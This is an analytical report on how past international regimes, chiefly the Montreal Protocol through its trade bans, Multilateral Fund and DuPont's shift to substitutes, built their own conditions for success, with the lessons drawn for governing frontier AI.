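# How past governance regimes created the conditions for their own success, and what this offers AI

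## What does it mean for a regime to create its own conditions for success?

An international regime is a treaty or set of rules together with the bodies that run it. Governments have set up regimes for trade, fisheries, weapons, pollution and much else. Some changed what states and companies do, others wrote down what their members were already doing, and a few collapsed. Explanations of these differences often start from how hard the problem was to solve or from the wording of the treaty. Another possibility is that a regime begins without something it needs, such as a reason for outsiders to join or a way of catching cheats, and then creates it. Whether this happens matters to people who work on rules for artificial intelligence (AI), because much of what such rules would need does not exist yet.

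Most of the evidence comes from three regimes. One is the Montreal Protocol, which governments concluded in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, which shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light. The agreement limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which manufacturers used in products such as refrigerators and spray cans. Both rich and poor countries had to make cuts, but poor countries had an easier schedule. By 1998 the parties had adjusted or amended the agreement seven times. It was clear by then that the ozone layer would get nearly all the protection still achievable, according to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, by the economist Scott Barrett (2008).

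The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957. It grew out of "Atoms for Peace", a 1953 American initiative to spread civilian nuclear technology. The agency promotes that technology and checks that nobody uses it to make weapons. These checks, called safeguards, include accounting for nuclear material, inspection and monitoring. The agency's powers to carry them out were limited at first and grew over decades.

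The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. It let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, and every other party promised not to acquire any and to accept IAEA safeguards. President John F. Kennedy had predicted that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have the bomb by the 1970s. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) counts ten that have ever had it, including South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal. How much of this gap the treaty explains is disputed.

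In this report, "frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. "Compute" means the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run them.

### Inherited and built conditions

A condition for success is a fact about incentives, capacity or expectations without which states and companies would not follow a regime's rules. A condition is inherited if it already existed when the regime began, and built if the regime created or greatly strengthened it. An inherited condition can easily matter more than a built one.

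Incentives are the gains and losses that make joining and complying a better or worse choice. Capacity covers money, staff, instruments and legal access, including whatever inspectors need to detect a violation. Expectations are beliefs about how a state ought to behave and how others will behave. Incentives and expectations correspond roughly to a familiar distinction in the study of compliance between a logic of consequences, in which actors weigh gains and losses, and a logic of appropriateness, in which they do what they think fitting. *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law* (Zaelke and Higdon, 2021) draws this distinction and argues that combining the two logics improves compliance more than either does alone. Peter Haas, writing on environmental agreements, describes regimes as a source of "institutional expectations and pressures" on states, so in his account a regime can supply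 expectations.

The rules on oil tankers are an example of building. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) retells the case from research by Ronald Mitchell. From 1954 an international rule capped the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but for more than two decades discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 a new convention, MARPOL, required tankers to carry segregated ballast tanks, which keep the sea water that steadies an empty ship from mixing with oil. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, so owners had strong reasons not to fit them. But a port official can check a tank or a certificate far more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean, and the convention allowed ports to bar or detain a ship without the right papers. One day's detention cost an operator some $20,000, much more than the usual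 fines. Compliance became almost perfect. The new rule supplied a capacity (something to inspect) and an incentive (a penalty large enough to matter), both of which the old rule had lacked.

Ozone is a more mixed case. Barrett calls its starting conditions "unusually favourable": ozone loss harms every country, the damage is large (mainly deaths from skin cancer), replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap, and the companies that made them were also the best placed to make the replacements. But he also writes that the treaty "made a huge difference", and that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight. He points to features of the treaty's design: limits on consumption as well as production, permanent cuts, a fund through which rich countries paid poor countries' costs, and a ban on trade in the chemicals with states outside the treaty. The companies' favourable position was arguably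 also partly a result of the design. They already had the know-how to make substitutes, but Barrett notes that the treaty opened markets for these as it closed the old ones, so much of the demand came from the treaty.

Starting conditions alone don't determine whether an institution forms. *Intergovernmental Institutions* (2020), a survey of a decade's research, concludes that the strategies of states and other actors can help an institution form despite obstacles or block it despite favorable conditions.

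Since regimes and favourable circumstances come mixed, a claim that a regime built a condition needs to pass three tests:

- **Baseline.** The condition was absent or weak before the regime, or before the change in its rules.
- **Mechanism.** There is a traceable chain of steps from something the regime did to the condition.
- **Counterfactual.** The condition would probably not have appeared otherwise.

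The tanker case does well on all three criteria. Discharges were far above the limit beforehand, the route from certificate to detention to installed tanks is short, and owners who had to pay for the tanks were unlikely to fit them unprompted. The ozone fund also does well. The treaty had no fund until the 1990 amendment, contributions had reached $2.27 billion by July 2007, and it is hard to see why rich countries would have paid for this purpose without an agreement. The chemical companies' ability to develop substitutes fails on baseline, at least in part.

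The counterfactual test is the hardest to apply, because nobody can observe the world without the treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest two rough stand-ins, conditions when the treaty was signed and a projection of the trend before it, and show how these can mislead. The arms treaties from the end of the Cold War look demanding by either measure; START, for instance, cut the warheads it covered by 40 percent. But the Soviet trend in arms production came from a political system that was about to disappear, so it is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties.

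### Does good compliance show that a regime worked?

The same article contains the main sceptical argument against giving regimes credit. Its target was a group of scholars that it calls the managerial school, among them Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. They had observed that states mostly comply with treaties although hardly anyone enforces them, and had concluded that non-compliance is usually a problem of ambiguity or lack of means, which negotiation, technical help and openness can fix. Downs and colleagues accept the observation and reject the conclusion. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

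1. States choose their treaties. Out of an enormous number of possible agreements they negotiate a few, and they seldom spend years on one that they expect members to keep breaking.
2. Treaties differ in depth, meaning how far they require states to depart from what they would have done anyway. A compliance rate contains no information about depth.
3. In many policy areas each state does best if it cheats while the others comply. There, the deeper the treaty, the more a state gains by cheating.
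4. Deep treaties therefore need heavier punishment to hold together than shallow ones.
5. Most treaties that ask states to cut back on some harmful behaviour are shallow, and carry little enforcement.

If this is right, we would expect to see good compliance, and that compliance gives no reason to think that states would keep a demanding treaty without enforcement.

The paper's model of the link between depth and punishment has two countries that both start with tariffs of 100 percent. If one cheats, the other goes back to high tariffs for a set number of periods. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if the punishment lasts two periods. Longer punishments support bigger cuts, but with diminishing returns, and even a permanent punishment supports a cut of no more than about 37 percent. The pattern matters more than the exact figures, which depend on the assumed payoffs and an interest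 rate of 5 percent.

A selection effect can make a treaty appear to have changed behaviour when its members would have behaved the same way without it. Suppose twenty fishing villages share a bay, and someone proposes a pledge not to fish at night. Twelve villages have no lamps and could not fish at night anyway, and they all sign. The eight villages with lamps do not sign, and they keep fishing at night. The pledge seems to work because every signatory complies, but it has changed nothing. Now suppose two of the villages with lamps also sign, and stop fishing at night because they signed. Every signatory still complies, but this time the pledge has had an effect. The compliance rate is the same in both cases, so an observer would have to find out which villages had lamps to tell the cases apart.

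Downs and colleagues use cases to support the argument's premise that most treaties are shallow. The first Soviet–American agreement on strategic arms froze land-based missile launchers at the existing level, and the second, SALT II, left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Cooperation did deepen over time in world trade and European integration, but enforcement grew with it.

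They count the Montreal Protocol among the shallow agreements. They write that most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification, and they quote a 1994 article by Barrett, which said the treaty "may not have increased global net benefits substantially". By 2008, Barrett was crediting the treaty's design with a great deal. His two statements don't flatly contradict each other, because the first was a hedged judgement about a young agreement, and by 2008 there was a much longer record of tightening. The timing of the cuts is also weaker evidence than it appears, since companies that see a treaty coming may make cuts before it binds them. Still, there is a serious case against using the ozone regime as proof of what treaties can do.

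Downs and colleagues concede that deep cooperation can work without much enforcement if the underlying situation changes so that states have less to gain by cheating. In their view, changes in technology, relative prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than all dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They set such changes aside because policymakers know so little about how to produce them on purpose. A regime that builds its own conditions for success would produce them on purpose, for example by making a substitute cheaper or a violation easier to see. Such regimes are therefore compatible with their sceptical argument, but good compliance is not enough to show that one exists, and the evidence has to come mostly from the counterfactual test.

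### Why the question comes up for AI

Proposals for governing AI often borrow from how earlier technologies were governed, and several prominent people have called for an "IAEA for AI". In a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer compared four earlier technologies on four features to find out what made them easy or hard to govern.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
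|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that authorities can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Only nuclear technology has a yes in every row. In 2024, Vermeer described AI as similar to it in that AI has civilian and military uses, demands a great deal of expertise and technology, and poses what some regard as a catastrophic risk. But a nuclear weapons programme produces fissile material, tests and missiles, which others can track, whereas AI development produces model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), code and interfaces. There is also no consensus on AI's risks comparable to the one that formed around nuclear weapons. Vermeer concludes that an IAEA-like body might suit AI if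 the technology stays expensive, if it depends on hardware that authorities can monitor, and if all parties agree that certain risks need reducing.

Vermeer's histories suggest that people can build and lose at least one of the conditions in the table, consensus. In the 1970s the US National Security Agency tried to hold back academic research on encryption and got into a public fight. In 1979 it began to talk with universities instead, and the two sides reached an understanding on when a security review was legitimate. That understanding decayed over the next two decades, partly because officials did not keep up the contact. The intangibility of software is harder to change through negotiation, which is one reason many proposals focus on chips.

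*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. These works address four problems: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The recurring differences they find between AI and nuclear technology include those in Vermeer's report, the speed of AI progress, and the leading role of private companies. Hatz's main finding is that the comparison is useful in three ways even if the two technologies are not closely alike. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for thinking about rivalry between states. It provides warnings, such as the failure of the 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under international control. It also widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss, because statesmen once took radical proposals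 seriously.

The finding deserves some caution because of how Hatz selected the works. She included only those that engage with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations for AI, so most of the writers had presumably decided beforehand that the comparison was worth making. She cites critics too, but a sample chosen this way will tend to make the analogy look useful.

Boudreaux and colleagues, as Hatz reports, argue that the NPT became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other's weapons and both saw an interest in limiting the number of nuclear states. They doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI before those powers have a similar understanding of what stability would mean for AI. If they are right about the NPT, the treaty inherited the condition that mattered most for its creation, and any conditions it created itself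 came later.

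## How did the Montreal Protocol make joining the better choice?

A country that stays outside an ozone treaty still benefits if the others stop releasing CFCs, because the ozone layer recovers for everyone. It also avoids the cost of changing its factories and refrigerators, and it may gain business, because production that has become illegal elsewhere can move to its territory. Economists call this shift leakage. The negotiators in Montreal had to deal with both the temptation to stay out and the damage that outsiders could do. They did this largely through Article 4 of the treaty, which covers trade with non-parties (states that have not joined).

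### What Article 4 prohibits

The treaty's original wording, in the United Nations Environment Programme's *Article 4*, restricted trade with non-parties in stages. Within one year of the treaty's entry into force, each party had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties. From January 1993, developing countries inside the treaty could not export the chemicals to non-parties. Within three years, the parties had to list products that contained the chemicals, and every party that did not object to the list then had a year to ban imports of those products from non-parties. Within five years, the parties had to decide whether they could also restrict products made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards washed in CFC solvent.

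Parties also had to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-parties. They could not offer new subsidies, credits or guarantees for plants and equipment that would help those countries produce the chemicals. These rules exempted technology for recycling, destroying or replacing the chemicals.

An exemption in the treaty also made the trade ban easier to defend. A non-party could keep trading if a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the treaty's limits and had reported data to show this. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) mentions this exemption among the points that would count in the treaty's favour if anyone challenged the ban under world trade rules, which nobody had done by 1997.

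The import ban on the original chemicals, five CFCs and three halons (used in fire extinguishers), began in January 1990. Later amendments added chemicals and extended the export ban, which had applied only to developing parties, to all parties. The current text, UNEP's *Article 4*, also defines non-parties separately for each chemical, so a state that has ratified the original treaty but not the amendment covering methyl bromide, a pesticide, counts as a party for CFCs but a non-party for methyl bromide.

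The list of products containing CFCs and halons took effect in May 1992, which gave parties until May 1993 to impose the ban. According to the OECD, it had six categories: vehicle air conditioners, refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and pre-polymers (ingredients for foam). The parties never drew up product lists for the chemicals they added later. By then the main producers had joined, and the chemicals would have disappeared before the product bans could start.

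The broadest of the planned bans never took effect. In the late 1980s manufacturers used CFCs to make a huge range of goods, from electronics to flash-frozen food, so a ban on everything made with them could have blocked many of the exports of a country outside the treaty. In 1993 the treaty's technology and economics panel examined whether customs officers could enforce such a ban. Officers could have detected traces of the chemicals in some goods, at great expense, but other goods, including electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, would have had no traces to detect. The panel advised against the ban, and the parties agreed at their meeting in Bangkok that year, though they asked the panel to review the question periodically.

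### What counts as consumption, and when the treaty took effect

The Montreal Protocol limits both production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, and it defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. If the treaty had limited production alone, a member could have closed its factories and bought the same quantity from a non-member. The consumption limit prevents this because it counts imports. Barrett credits it with reducing leakage, the shift of production to non-members, and so with making membership more attractive.

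The formula also gave exporters a reason to recruit new parties. From 1993, a country could no longer subtract exports to non-parties when calculating its consumption. If 20 of the 30 exported tonnes in the example went to a non-party, the exporter's calculated consumption would rise from 80 to 100 tonnes, and it would have to make deeper cuts at home. It could avoid this by ending sales to that country or persuading it to join.

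The rule on entry into force addressed a different worry, that a few early members would bear costs while their competitors waited. The treaty would take effect on 1 January 1989 only if at least eleven states or bodies such as the European Community had ratified it, and if together they accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. Ratifying early therefore carried little risk. The consumption threshold also meant that the trade ban would have force from its first day, because the members would already make up most of the market. Amendments have had a lower bar, usually twenty ratifications.

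### Why outsiders could believe the threat

A country that stops trading with another usually hurts itself too, so the harsher the threatened punishment, the more reason the target has to doubt that it will be carried out. Barrett contrasts threats that fail for this reason with one that worked. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, which the World Trade Organization (WTO) found illegal. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that both parties hoped to win in the next presidential election. WTO rules allowed the EU to impose these tariffs, and it had an interest in doing so. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

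According to Barrett, the threat in Article 4 was credible because the ban protected the countries that imposed it. If a member closed its CFC plants but still imported CFCs from non-members, its makers of substitutes would lose sales to a cheaper foreign product, and the ozone layer would benefit less. The member would therefore want to block these imports even if doing so never led another country to join. Non-members could see this, so they had little reason to hope that members would relent.

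The argument is strongest for import bans. Under an export ban, a member's own chemical companies lose some customers in non-member countries. Those customers may then build their own plants, which would again cause leakage by moving production to non-members. The clauses against exporting CFC technology and subsidising such plants make sense as a way to prevent this.

Barrett also writes that Montreal's trade restrictions "have not been imposed", because the threat was enough. Read literally, this is hard to reconcile with the dates. The ban on importing the chemicals had been in force for more than a year when China joined in 1991, and for about two years when South Korea and India joined in 1992. But the ban on products containing the chemicals was not due until May 1993, and the ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them never came. Most of the pressure on these three countries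 therefore came from the restrictions they would face later if they stayed out.

### A worked example of the participation threshold

Under Article 4, each new member shrinks the market still open to outsiders, so the value of joining depends on who else has joined. The participation threshold is the number of members above which outsiders do better by joining. An invented example shows how this threshold arises and how a payment changes it.

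Suppose there are 100 identical countries. Joining costs each one a net 8, which is the expense of giving up the chemicals minus the country's gain from its own cuts. Trade with each partner is worth 0.2, and the ban ends all trade between members and outsiders. Suppose *k* of the other 99 countries have joined.

- A country that joins can trade with the *k* members and pays the cost of 8, so it ends up with 0.2*k* − 8.
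- A country that stays out can trade with the other 99 − *k* outsiders, so it ends up with 0.2 × (99 − *k*).

Joining is better when 0.2*k* − 8 is greater than 0.2 × (99 − *k*), which rearranges to 0.2 × (2*k* − 99) > 8, so *k* must be above 69.5 and the threshold is 70. The benefit from other countries' cuts doesn't appear in the calculation because a country gets it whether or not it joins.

If each country that joins receives a payment of 4, the net cost of joining falls to 4, the condition becomes 0.2 × (2*k* − 99) > 4, and the threshold drops to 60.

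| Other members (*k*) | Stay out | Join, no payment | Join, payment of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8 | −8.0 | −4.0 |
| 59 | 8.0 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| 60 | 7.8 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 69 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 9.8 |
| 70 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| 99 | 0.0 | 11.8 | 15.8 |

These numbers produce two stable outcomes. If no country has joined, none wants to, and if every country has joined, none wants to leave. The ban makes the second outcome possible, since joining without it would cost 8 and gain nothing in trade. But the ban can't move countries from the first outcome to the second, so something else has to bring in the first 70.

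Payments can help bring countries in, and far less money is needed if there is also a ban. Suppose 60 countries have joined for reasons of their own. With a ban, paying 4 to each of the next ten costs 40 and brings membership to 70, after which the remaining 30 join without being paid. Without a ban, all 40 would need slightly more than 8 each, or over 320 altogether.

Letting a country pay later has a similar effect. If the 8 is a single bill that the country can pay ten years later, and it discounts future money at 5 percent a year, the bill is worth about 4.9 today and the threshold falls from 70 to 62.

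A trade ban could in principle hold together a treaty that leaves every country worse off, so the fact that a ban attracts members doesn't show that the treaty is worth having. When every country joins, each has 11.8 from trade after its costs, compared with 19.8 under no treaty, so each is better off only if it values the other 99 countries' cuts at more than 8. Ozone was a fairly easy case. In 1989 the parties' economic panel judged that the benefits of protecting the ozone layer were undoubtedly much greater than the costs of reducing CFCs and halons.

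The example leaves out most of what made the real negotiations difficult. Countries differ in size, and a large one that can supply its own market loses less from a trade ban than a small exporter. Article 4 covered only some goods, so the trade at stake was a small part of most countries' total. Costs fell over time as companies developed substitutes. Countries also look ahead, so some will join before the threshold is passed because they expect it to be, and others will wait in the hope of a payment. In the example, members also enforce the ban, nobody smuggles, and each country is a single actor with one set of interests.

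### The grace period and the Multilateral Fund

The 1987 treaty let developing countries delay their cuts by ten years if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year. For CFCs, this eventually meant a freeze in 1999 and a complete phase-out by 2010. In the meantime, developed countries could produce up to 15 percent above their own limits to supply developing countries and spare them from building new plants.

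Even with the delay, very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before 1990, the OECD study reports. Their governments had little reason to slow growth for a problem that richer countries had caused. Their absence mattered greatly for the ozone layer because India and China held nearly 40 percent of the world's population, and rising incomes would soon let many millions of their people buy refrigerators and air conditioners.

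At their London meeting in 1990, the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. The fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra expense of things such as building a refrigerator factory that uses a substitute instead of CFCs. Developed countries contribute according to the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget. The first budget, for 1991 to 1993, was $160 million, plus another $80 million for the accession of India and China. The parties agreed on a further $510 million for 1994 to 1996 and $540 million for 1997 to 1999.

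These sums were small compared with the industry they were meant to change. In 1987 American companies sold more than $500 million of CFCs a year, over twice the fund's budget for its first three years. By 1997 the World Bank, one of four agencies that carry out the fund's projects, had a $250 million portfolio and expected it to eliminate over 50,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by how much each damages ozone, at roughly $5 per kilogram.

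The Protocol also gave developing countries a share of control over the money. The fund's executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones, and when it cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority of each group. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000) describes how the committee rejected all of the agencies' work programmes at its third meeting because they were confusing and overlapped. The agencies were shocked, and coordinated better afterwards. Much of the fund's spending went to companies in developed countries that sold equipment, chemicals and expertise, which presumably made those countries' contributions easier to defend at home.

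The London meeting changed the voting rules as well. By a two-thirds vote, the parties can tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, and the decision binds even the parties that voted against it. Originally the two-thirds had to include parties accounting for at least half of consumption, which gave the rich countries the main say. After London, the two-thirds had to include a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed ones. A developing country that joined after this change knew that the rich countries could not speed up its schedule against the wishes of most developing members.

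Both inducements had side effects. Some countries quickly added capacity to produce the chemicals so they could claim more compensation for closing it, and each tightening of the limits became a negotiation about money. The grace period kept CFCs legal in some countries while they grew scarce in others, which made smuggling easier to hide. A 1997 estimate put illegal trade at 20,000 tonnes a year. DeSombre attributes the demand for smuggled CFCs mainly to American taxes on CFCs and the cost of converting old car air conditioners, and she expected the black market to shrink as those cars wore out.

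### Why South Korea, China and India joined

South Korea is the clearest case of the trade threat working. Its production of the chemicals rose from 36 percent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 percent in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates put its adaptation costs far above what it could expect from the fund. But in 1989 it exported $13.5 billion of electronics, much of it to the United States and Europe, and its factories cleaned components with CFCs. If it stayed out of the protocol, Article 4 could close those markets to goods made with the chemicals. South Korea joined in 1992. It later agreed not to draw on the fund, after its consumption per person rose above the limit for developing countries and it temporarily lost that status.

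The threat that probably weighed most with the Korean government was a ban on goods made with CFCs. A year after South Korea joined, the panel reported that this ban was impracticable. This complicates Barrett's account. The threat was credible in that members had an interest in keeping such goods out, but they could not tell which goods had been made with CFCs. The threat worked because the parties had given themselves five years to find out whether a ban was feasible, and South Korea had to decide whether to join before they had an answer.

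A ban on trade with members would have hurt China and India less than it would have hurt South Korea, because both had very large home markets and could hope to supply themselves. Both said they would join only if the rich countries provided adequate finance, and the hard bargaining that followed produced the fund, including an extra $80 million set aside for the two countries. China joined the next year and India the year after.

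Trade still played some part. India had been planning to expand its production and use of CFCs. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, it joined in 1992 because it could not make deals with countries that had signed, which was shrinking its potential market, and because members were promised payments to help them phase out CFCs. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58 percent between 1988 and 1991, while firms there that had switched to CFC-free technology increased their exports. The fall came before the product ban, so customers' preferences or their anticipation of the ban must explain it. According to the OECD study, the experience helped persuade China to bring forward its complete phase-out of CFCs and halons by five years, to 2005.

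The two countries may have been able to ask for more. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theory analysis of the treaty, argues that developing countries did not exploit their relatively strong bargaining position over payments. It also argues that the ten-year grace period was a source of instability, since a member that has not yet had to cut anything can still change its mind.

Joining in the early 1990s committed China and India to very little in the short run. Between 1986 and 1994, China's consumption of CFCs and halons nearly doubled, from 46,600 to 90,900 tonnes, and India's almost tripled, from 2,390 to 7,000. The rules allowed both increases. A sceptic in the manner of Downs and colleagues could say, with some justification, that the treaty got these countries to join by requiring nothing of them. The later record weakens much of this objection. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023),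 in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, find that developing countries were on average below their limits for most of the schedule and often began to cut before they had to. But they also cite evidence that China later produced CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, in violation of its commitments.

### Trade threats or payments?

In 1990 the treaty had hardly any developing countries as members, but by 1997 it had 163 parties. The 24 states still outside had about 120 million people in total, and none was a significant producer or consumer of ozone-depleting substances. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. The OECD study interprets this pattern as a threshold effect, in which the fund brought in China and India and the trade ban then made staying out too costly for almost everyone else. The study also says that nobody can separate the contributions of the various incentives.

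A country's decisions might follow its neighbours' because of the trade ban, or because all of them learned at the same time that the ozone hole was real and substitutes were available. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016) models treaty formation as a game in which governments decide again in each period whether to join. Participation is a strategic complement if each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest, which speeds up the treaty's formation, and a strategic substitute if each new member makes free-riding more tempting, which slows it down. In the model, the net benefit of membership also rises over time for every country, which could produce a rush of ratifications by itself. To show that countries were reacting to each other, the analysis has to find an influence beyond this common trend.

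Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, tested whether states' decisions to ratify the Montreal Protocol depended on the decisions of others, and found little sign that they did. This counts against the idea that the trade ban drove participation through pressure from trading partners. It doesn't rule it out, because in a threshold model most changes in membership have no effect on behaviour. In the worked example above, a country behaves the same way whether 20 others have joined or 50. A test for steady influence across all countries could miss an effect that appears only near the threshold.

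Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman counted 44 regional trade agreements with clauses that require members to control ozone-depleting chemicals or comply with the Montreal Protocol. They found that countries in more trade agreements, and in more agreements with ozone clauses, tended to ratify the protocol's amendments sooner. For the London amendment, each trade agreement was associated with a 36 to 45 percent higher chance of ratifying in a given year, and each ozone clause added another 22 to 30 percent. For the Copenhagen amendment of 1992, the increases were 14 to 33 percent for each trade agreement and another 34 to 180 percent for each ozone clause.

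The direction is the same in both cases, but the size varies widely, from 34 to 180, depending on which of two statistical models is used. Countries that were becoming more open to international agreements might have signed more trade deals and ratified more amendments, without one causing the other. The results do not cover the original treaty, because most countries had joined it before the first trade agreements with ozone clauses appeared in 1994. Those clauses came too late to have affected China, India or South Korea.

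A broader comparison supports the same conclusion but has a similar weakness. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* covers 647 environmental agreements and finds that those with provisions restricting economic activity tend to have more amendments. It proposes that businesses in outside states press their governments to join, much as in the Korean case. But governments may include trade provisions in the treaties they already intend to develop, in which case the provisions would reflect commitment rather than cause it.

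Slow ratification suggests that the threat of trade bans had limits. A state that had not ratified an amendment faced a ban on trade in the chemicals it covered, yet developing countries took an average of 6.9 years to ratify the original treaty, 7.8 years for the London amendment and 7.9 years for the Copenhagen amendment. It took until 2012 for every country to ratify both amendments. Many small states probably traded too little in these chemicals for the threat to speed up ratification.

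When the parties met in London in 1990, the import ban had only just begun and the product bans were years away, so developing countries had little experience of being outside the treaty. The years before 1990 therefore do not show that the trade threat was useless without money. It is also risky to credit the later rush of members to the fund alone, because the fund arrived together with new voting rules and a promise of technology on "fair and most favourable conditions".

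Individual countries' decisions are better evidence than the totals. No rich country received payments, so payments cannot explain why any of them joined, although most had their own reasons for wanting the treaty. South Korea is the best evidence that a trade threat can bring in a reluctant country, because it joined with a great deal of export trade at risk and little prospect of compensation. China and India said beforehand what payment they wanted in return for joining, and they joined in 1991 and 1992, after the rich countries had agreed to pay. Nothing in the record suggests that the trade ban alone would have brought them in that early.

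## Why did CFC producers come to support the phase-out?

Whether governments can keep a promise to give up CFCs depends on the companies that make and use them. The main producers had fought restrictions for over a decade. In March 1988, six months after governments signed the treaty in Montreal, the largest producer, DuPont of the United States, announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. If DuPont changed course because of the treaty, then producer support was a condition the treaty built. But DuPont may have changed for its own reasons and then pressed for a treaty that suited it, in which case the condition was largely inherited and the treaty deserves less credit.

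### DuPont's position from 1974 to 1988

In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the theory that CFCs destroy ozone. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), which draws on the cooperation of DuPont officials, reports that the company responded by helping to pay for academic research and pledging to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. DuPont also argued against regulation, saying that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people.

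DuPont's customers began turning away from CFCs before the US government restricted them. In 1975 the consumer-goods company Johnson Wax said it would remove CFCs from its spray cans, and others followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The government banned most CFC aerosols soon after. Most European governments rejected such a ban, so American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the global market while their European competitors kept selling. American factories had spare capacity, and CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for more than ten years.

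DuPont also looked for substitutes, spending some $70 million on the research in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. The candidates were too toxic or too expensive, and the company stopped the research in the early 1980s. By then scientists had lowered their estimates of future ozone loss, the Reagan administration opposed new rules, and customers had no reason to pay several times more for a substitute while CFCs were legal.

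The threat of regulation returned in 1985, when British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that only an immediate 85 percent cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to model how growing CFC sales would affect ozone, and found significant losses in almost every scenario. DuPont concluded internally that production should not increase. In September 1986 it announced its support for international limits, although it wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted 10.

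In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a scientific review with McFarland as its only industry member, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent. Older models had predicted losses only in the long term. Within a week DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. One of its executives later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week, but Maxwell and Briscoe say management had made the commercial decision in 1986. They also report that a vice-president wanted DuPont to announce first because he expected other producers to act if it waited, and he wanted DuPont to get most of the public credit.

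### What DuPont stood to gain

By 1986 CFCs brought in about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, and the company had to give large customers substantial discounts. Forecasts put the price of substitutes at 5 to 10 times that of the main CFCs. Few competitors could make them, because production required difficult chemical engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment. Most buyers could afford the higher price, since the coolant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But they would not pay it while they could still buy CFCs, so the market for substitutes depended on government action.

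Some observers have suggested that DuPont supported a ban because its CFC patents had expired. DuPont officials predictably denied this to Maxwell and Briscoe, but the dates support them. General Motors' laboratories developed the chemicals in the 1920s, so the original patents had expired decades before DuPont changed its position in 1986. Their expiry may help explain why profit margins were thin, but it can't explain the timing of the change.

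DuPont's experience with aerosols better explains why it wanted a treaty and not just an American law. A strict domestic law would again have hurt American producers while European ones kept their customers. DuPont would support the treaty only if American officials assured it that the terms would give European producers no advantage. The Europeans suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough in substitutes, and at first they accepted only limits that allowed some growth. AI companies face similar suspicions about their motives when they ask for regulation of their own industry.

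Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont's pursuit of its interests, along with the ozone hole and the threat of domestic regulation, shaped the treaty. But the treaty also had an effect. Barrett argues that it opened a market for CFC substitutes, which fits DuPont's decision to abandon its research on them in the early 1980s, when no government was about to create that market.

### Did the treaty redirect research?

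Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote that the protocol moved industry "in directions that two years earlier had been considered impossible". He supported this with articles from a newspaper and a trade magazine. Others, including the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, have claimed that American manufacturers were already switching to safe alternatives before the treaty. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) tested these accounts by counting patents and scientific articles.

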